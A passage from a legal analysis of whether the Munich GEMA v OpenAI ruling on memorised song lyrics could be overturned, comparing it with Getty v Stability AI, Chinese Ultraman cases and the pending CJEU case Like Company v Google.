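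In the United States, rightsholders would also have to overcome fair use, a defence that OpenAI does not have in Germany. It looks weak for complete lyrics, because they serve the same purpose as the lyrics publishers license to websites and streaming services. In 2025, the judge in *Bartz*, a suit by book authors against Anthropic, treated training on books as fair use but stressed that the case would have been different if users had received infringing copies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because it is against the law.

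An American court could therefore find that training on the nine songs was lawful but that reproducing their lyrics in ChatGPT's answers was not. OpenAI would then have to filter those answers but could keep its models, which would be much easier for it than complying with the Munich judgment.

### An English ruling on watermarks

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Early versions sometimes put Getty's watermark on the pictures they generated. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice gave judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025.

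Stability argued that users completely controlled the output, including any watermarks, because they wrote the prompts. Smith disagreed, partly because Stability was responsible for the model's weights, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Weights are the main parameters that training adjusts, so Smith's reasoning is close to the Munich judges' reasoning about OpenAI.

Another law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, adds that users do not gain control of the output through their prompt as long as they keep to Stable Diffusion's terms of use. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith also left open the possibility that users are responsible if they deliberately try to generate infringing pictures. The Munich judges left open a similar possibility for users who provoke an output.

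The English ruling still supports GEMA only indirectly, because Smith was deciding whether Stability had used Getty's trade marks in the course of its business. She did not decide who makes a copy of a photograph. The facts also made it easier to reject Stability's argument, since somebody who asks for a picture of a football match seldom wants another company's watermark across it, whereas GEMA's lawyers wanted the lyrics. The infringement was also narrow, as Smith found only that at least one user of certain early versions of Stability's model would have received a watermark.

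Getty had also brought a copyright claim over the outputs but withdrew it after Stability blocked the prompts in question, as Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Smith therefore did not have to decide who was responsible under copyright law. She rejected a separate argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, and Getty got permission to take that point to the Court of Appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

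If GEMA sued in England, it could rely on Smith's remarks about control. British copyright law also holds people liable for *authorising* others to copy unlawfully. OpenAI would probably cite a 1988 House of Lords decision about Amstrad, which sold a hi-fi system that could copy one cassette onto another. The Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised piracy, because the buyer decided what to copy. But unlike OpenAI's models, which contained the lyrics, Amstrad's machines came without the music.

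Holding the user responsible would have harsher consequences in the United Kingdom than in Germany. The United Kingdom has had no general exception for private copying since a court struck down a short-lived one in 2015. A father who asked ChatGPT for a Christmas song could therefore infringe copyright if the law treated him as the person making the copy.

### Two Chinese rulings on Ultraman

Ultraman is a Japanese television superhero, and a company with rights to the character sued AI services in two Chinese cities.

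The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled first, in February 2024. The defendant ran a website with AI chat and drawing functions that produced pictures of Ultraman when a request contained his name. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the court held that the company had itself infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It ordered the company to take technical measures against such pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan (roughly €1,300). Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* notes that the rights holder had entered the prompts itself, but the court still held the company liable.

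The company in the Guangzhou case used another firm's model through a programming interface. Because it had not trained the model, the court refused to order it to delete Ultraman from the training data. Holding such a company liable goes further than the Munich ruling, which relied heavily on OpenAI's role in training. The Guangzhou court might well hold an online shop directly liable if its chatbot, built on GPT-4o, recited a song.

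The Hangzhou case concerned a platform where users could train LoRA models. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small addition to an image model that enables it to draw a particular character or style. Users had trained some on Ultraman. The platform's homepage displayed AI-generated pictures under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025).

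The courts in Hangzhou held the platform liable only as a contributor. On appeal, the judges found that the platform should have known about the infringing training and had not taken effective steps to prevent it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The rights holder had asked for 300,000 yuan, according to Hogan Lovells, but received 30,000. The platform also had to remove the infringing pictures and models, but not everything related to Ultraman, because users can use the character lawfully, for example for study or research. The appeal ruling of 30 December 2024 is final, according to Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI-generated content and copyright infringement in China*.

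In November 2025, a Shanghai court held a user directly liable but cleared the platform in a case about Medusa, a character from a fantasy series. The platform had a complaints procedure and terms that protected intellectual property, and the court saw no evidence that it was at fault.

| Court | Direct infringer | Provider's position | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, February 2024 | The provider | Liable for its own infringement | Its service drew Ultraman when a user named him |
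| Hangzhou, December 2024 | Users | Liable as a contributor | It should have known and did too little |
| Shanghai, November 2025 | The user | Not liable | It had taken reasonable precautions |

The facts in GEMA are closest to those in the Guangzhou case. GEMA's lawyers named a song without supplying any of its lyrics, much as the rights holder in Guangzhou named Ultraman without supplying a picture. OpenAI had also trained the model itself, which strengthens the case against it.

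The Hangzhou approach would fit better if a user uploaded a songbook to a custom ChatGPT agent and shared the agent with others. The protected text would come from the user, and OpenAI's liability would depend on what it should have known and done. On GEMA's actual facts, OpenAI might still lose under that approach, because it had known for years that its models memorise training texts. But it could defend itself by showing that its precautions were good enough, a defence the Munich judges did not allow because they treated it as a direct infringer.

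## Could the ruling be overturned?

OpenAI has a realistic chance of overturning the finding that its models contain copies of the lyrics. It looks much less likely to escape liability for ChatGPT's answers, because most of the reasoning about the answers does not depend on a language model legally being a copy.

The sixth senate of the Munich Higher Regional Court is handling the appeal. Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's database of laws and court rulings, lists the appeal without a decision date. Neither side appears to have published its written arguments or a hearing date. OpenAI had told the regional court that an appeal hearing was about 18 months away, which would be around spring 2027 if counted from the judgment. The news service MLex expected the appeal to focus on memorisation. OpenAI will probably also repeat its arguments that the user makes the copies and that OpenAI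 makes nothing available to the public, since it lost on both.

### What can the appeal judges change?

In a German appeal, the higher court decides questions of law for itself but must accept the regional court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. The parties can introduce new facts only in limited circumstances, for example if they could not reasonably have presented them earlier.

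The appeal judges can decide differently on whether lyrics in a model's parameters count as a "reproduction" without hearing new evidence, because that is a question of law. Whether the lyrics got into the parameters is a question of fact, and to reopen it OpenAI would have to show that the regional court's finding is doubtful. It could point out how briefly the judges dealt with the possibility that ChatGPT's output matched the lyrics by coincidence. That argument might work for the 15 words of "Männer", but it is unlikely to work for the much longer passage from "Über den Wolken".

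The losing side could then appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which reviews only questions of law. The Munich appeal judges should allow this if the case is of fundamental importance, which it seems to be. If they refuse, the loser can ask the Federal Court of Justice for permission. GEMA could also use OpenAI's appeal to revive its claim over false attribution, though there is no public report that it has. A final result may be years away.

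### When does a German court have to ask the EU court?

The rights at stake come from the InfoSoc Directive, and the CJEU has final authority over what that directive means. A national court that is unsure can pause its case and send the CJEU questions. It then applies the answers to the case.

GEMA asked the regional court to refer questions to the CJEU, and OpenAI suggested it too, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The judges refused (paragraphs 309 to 312). GEMA's request fits its aim of clarifying the law, because an answer from the CJEU would apply in every EU country.

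The judges could refuse to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) because the parties could appeal. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only a court of last resort has to refer an unresolved question of EU law that its decision depends on. The Munich Higher Regional Court may refer the case but doesn't have to, since the loser can still seek an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That court must refer the question unless the CJEU has already answered it or the answer leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

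Whether a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them seems open to doubt. The regional judges considered the law unsettled, and a week earlier an English judge had decided that Stable Diffusion's model was not an infringing copy. If the case reaches the Federal Court of Justice and depends on this point, that court will probably refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

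GEMA now has less reason to want a referral to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), because it has a judgment in its favour and a referral would delay the final decision. *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the first CJEU case about generative AI, reached the court in April 2025 and was still undecided 20 months later. German courts can also suspend a case while the CJEU considers a similar question from another court, so the Munich judges could wait for *Like Company* instead of referring their own questions.

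### Dolphins at Lake Balaton

Like Company publishes news websites in Hungary and earns advertising revenue based on how many people visit them. In July 2023 one of these sites, balatonkornyeke.hu, published a 579-word article about Kozsó, a well-known singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The publisher asked Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard, to summarise the site's coverage of the plan in Hungarian. It received a detailed summary and sued Google.

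The lawsuit relies on a right that a 2019 EU directive gives to press publishers but that songwriters do not have. The right protects press publications against online use by internet services and is separate from the journalists' copyright. It does not cover individual words or very short extracts.

The Hungarian court suspended the case and sent the CJEU four questions, set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). In simpler words, they ask:

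1. Does a chatbot's answer communicate a press article to the public if part of its text is identical to the article and long enough to be protected? Does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
2. Is training a language model a form of reproduction?
3. If it is, does the exception for text and data mining allow it?
4. If a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of an article, and the answer shows all or part of that article, does the chatbot's provider reproduce it?

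The last question is very close to the dispute in Munich, because a user who refers to an article on a certain website supplies about as much of its text as GEMA's lawyers supplied of the lyrics of "Bochum".

Google's defence also resembles OpenAI's. It said that Gemini is a creative tool with no fixed database, and that it can show a modified version of an article if the user has already supplied the original. Google argued that Gemini's answer reached no new public because every internet user could already read the article. It added that most of the answer was hallucinated and that the rest consisted only of some facts from the article.

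The CJEU heard the case on 10 March 2026 in its Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges that hears important cases, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google. Judge Octavia Spineanu-Matei, who is preparing the case for her colleagues, asked whether Google acknowledged the risk of memorisation. Google's lawyer replied that statistical systems cannot rule it out completely, but that there was no evidence of it in this case, Courthouse News reported.

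### What did the Advocate General propose?

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) not to answer the two questions about training, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He considered them hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an online use of a press publication.

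He still gave his view that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training on protected works. However, a developer needs lawful access to the works and may not collect them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*).

This view conflicts with part of the Munich ruling. According to the editors' summary on Gesetze Bayern, the exception covers copies made to assemble the training data, but not copies made in training itself (paragraph 193). If the CJEU adopted the Advocate General's view, German courts could hardly keep that distinction. But even if developers could analyse songs in training, it would not follow that they could keep the lyrics in the finished model.

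The opinion's separate passage on the trained model itself is in the hypothetical part, where Szpunar warned that some of his views were provisional. The press release reports no conclusion about memorised text. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, had predicted that the CJEU could probably avoid deciding whether a model is a copy. If the CJEU declines to answer the questions on training, that prediction will probably come true, and the Munich appeal judges will have no binding answer on the point OpenAI seems most eager to contest.

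The opinion is more useful on the chatbot's answers. According to the press release, the press publishers' right protects the way an article expresses the news, not the facts. Whether a chatbot infringes the reproduction right depends partly on how it got the article, for example by bypassing a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. The right to make the article available is generally infringed if the chatbot *systematically* reuses wording in this way.

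The Advocate General would hold the provider responsible in either of two situations:

- Such uses are inherent in its business model.
- It has not taken adequate measures that counter them credibly and effectively.

Neither condition depends on what the user typed. This weakens OpenAI's main argument about ChatGPT's answers, which is that the user is responsible for them.

Other parts of the test would favour OpenAI more than the Munich court's approach. Somebody who wanted to sing "Über den Wolken" might not need another source after reading ChatGPT's verse and chorus, but 15 correct words of "Männer" among invented lines would not replace the original lyrics. GEMA can reply that the press publishers' right exists to protect an investment. For authors' copyright, *Infopaq* and *Mio* require only that original elements of the work be recognisable, not that the copy could replace the original.

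The word "systematically" could cause GEMA more difficulty. The regional judges considered it enough that users could access the lyrics, so they did not need to know how often GEMA's lawyers had failed to get them. If the CJEU required recognisable text to appear regularly, and applied that requirement to authors as well as publishers, GEMA might have to show how reliably ChatGPT produces each song.

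Under the new test for responsibility, an appeal court might also need to hear evidence about OpenAI's precautions, which the regional judges did not examine. OpenAI calls memorisation a rare bug, so it would deny that giving out lyrics is inherent in its business. The case would then depend on whether its precautions were credible and effective. GEMA would start with an advantage because its lawyers had obtained the lyrics with ordinary questions.

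The opinion does not bind the CJEU, though Cornelißen notes that the court often follows such advice. Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has confirmed the central one, that publishers can bargain. The judges are now deliberating. Their interpretation will bind any national court that faces the same question, including the courts in Munich, but the judges may well answer only for press articles that a chatbot looks up online.

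### Retrieved text and memorised text

A chatbot can reproduce a text in two ways. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the web or another collection when the user asks a question and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on both those passages and its training. The model can also reproduce text it memorised during training, without the software looking anything up.

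The dolphin summary almost certainly came from retrieval. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that the training data for that version of Gemini ended in February 2023, five months before the article appeared. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave out the lyrics in GEMA's evidence without searching the web. A ruling limited to retrieval would therefore not decide GEMA's case.

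The Munich judges could still draw on its reasoning, and both sides could use it. GEMA could argue that the case for holding a provider responsible is stronger when the model has memorised the text. A website operator can usually stop a retrieval-based chatbot from using an article by taking it down or putting it behind a paywall, but a songwriter cannot remove lyrics from OpenAI's parameters.

OpenAI could answer that Google deliberately built Gemini to retrieve and reuse articles, which fits the Advocate General's phrase about uses inherent in a business model. By contrast, OpenAI says it tries to prevent memorisation.

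GEMA has the better argument about who makes the copy, because that depends on who controls the process, not on whether the result was wanted. OpenAI's argument is better if the CJEU bases responsibility on business models and precautions.

The two situations also involve different copies. A RAG system may copy the article while fetching it, and the opinion treats these technical copies separately from the answer. GEMA's chats had no such step, so only what the CJEU decides about the answer itself could apply to them.

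### What have scholars advised?

*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) urged the CJEU not to decide too much. The Society, a group of scholars that takes no money or instructions from interested parties, called the Hungarian court's questions "factually murky" because they mix up chatbots, language models and search engines. They also mix up training with the display of an answer, and authors' works with press publications.

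The society suggested that, if the CJEU accepts the case, it should consider the first and fourth questions together, since both concern what the chatbot displays. It feared that a rash decision would push Europe towards a market of licensed AI services from foreign multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or get paid. The Advocate General's advice to concentrate on the chatbot's answers is close to what the society wanted. Alexander Peukert, who co-wrote the society's comment, rejects the Munich court's view that a model contains copies.

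Bonadio and colleagues go further in Google's favour. They conclude that training is not reproduction as such, because it records statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. They also hold individual users, not providers, responsible for a chatbot's outputs, whether these come from the model's parameters or from retrieval. Google funded the study, and its main conclusions closely match Google's defence, though they also say that creators must receive adequate payment.

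This gives OpenAI some academic support on the outputs, which it largely lacked in the debate immediately after the Munich ruling. But the study is less helpful on the facts of the case. Bonadio and colleagues accept that models sometimes memorise texts and that song lyrics are among the most likely to be memorised. They argue that a model is still not a repository from which users can retrieve particular works at will. That is true for most of its training data, but in GEMA's tests a title and a short question were enough to retrieve at least part of each song.

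At the hearing in March, the Advocate General suggested that a court might have to look at everything from training to answer as a whole, at least to determine where the damage occurred. Guadamuz (2026), who also co-wrote the study, objected in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* that this would let courts find copying in an answer merely because copying had taken place in training. The Advocate General's opinion, however, discusses training and answers separately. The objection would not apply to the Munich judgment either, because the judges there compared the answers with the original lyrics and found the songwriters' own words in them.

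Guadamuz prefers to compare the model to a person who reads a text in one country and then recites or summarises it in another, to show that training and answering are separate acts. The comparison also suggests that OpenAI could win on whether its models contain copies of the lyrics and still lose over ChatGPT's answers. A singer's memory of "Bochum" would not normally be called a copy, but if the singer writes out the lyrics for everyone who asks, the singer is copying them, not the people asking.

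### Which findings would fall together?

The Munich court used memorisation to explain where the words in ChatGPT's answers came from. It also drew the legal conclusion that memorisation makes the model's parameters themselves a copy of the lyrics. The ban on keeping the lyrics in the models depends on both the factual explanation and the legal conclusion, while the findings about the answers depend on little more than the factual explanation.

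The judges held at paragraph 262 that OpenAI could communicate the lyrics to the public without holding a physical copy. This holding would still apply if the model's parameters were not a copy, and the judges seem to have included it partly to cover that possibility.

At paragraph 277, the court directly mentions memorisation when explaining who makes the copies in the answers, but its reasons concern who controls what appears on the screen. OpenAI would still have trained the models on the lyrics and run the system that wrote them out, however the law classifies the models' parameters.

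The judges relied on memorisation most heavily in paragraph 265, where they held that OpenAI would be liable even as an intermediary, partly because it knew that its models memorise training data. If memorisation is not copying, knowing about it does not amount to knowing about an infringement. GEMA would then have to rely on OpenAI's knowledge that memorised texts can appear in answers. The studies from 2021 and 2023 help GEMA here, since the researchers found the training texts in the models' output.

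The main possibilities on appeal compare as follows:

| If the appeal judges decide that... | Ban on lyrics in the models | Ban on lyrics in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| the parameters are not a copy | Falls | Stands |
| the text and data mining exception covers lyrics in a model | Falls | Stands |
| users make the copies in the answers | Stands | Falls for copying, stands for making available |
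| OpenAI is only an intermediary in making the lyrics available | Stands | Stands for copying; for making available, depends on OpenAI's knowledge and precautions |
| a match was a coincidence | Falls for that song | Probably falls for that song |

In the first two situations, OpenAI could keep its models and filter the answers. It would still owe damages for the answers, but GEMA could no longer claim a fee for copies in the models, and OpenAI's share of the legal costs would probably shrink.

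The appeal judges could also take a middle course on the models. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current US law. A German court that took the same approach could uphold the ban for these nine songs, because ordinary questions had produced recognisable lyrics, without concluding that a model infringes whenever an expert with full access could recover a text. Oddly, though, if people can extract the lyrics only through ChatGPT, adding a good filter might mean that the model no longer contains a copy, even though its parameters are unchanged.

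To escape the output ban completely, OpenAI would have to persuade the appeal judges both that users make the copies and that it does not itself make the lyrics available. The Advocate General's test could help with both, because he applies the same conditions to reproducing a text and to making it available. To meet them, OpenAI would have to show that giving out lyrics is not inherent in its business and that its precautions are effective.
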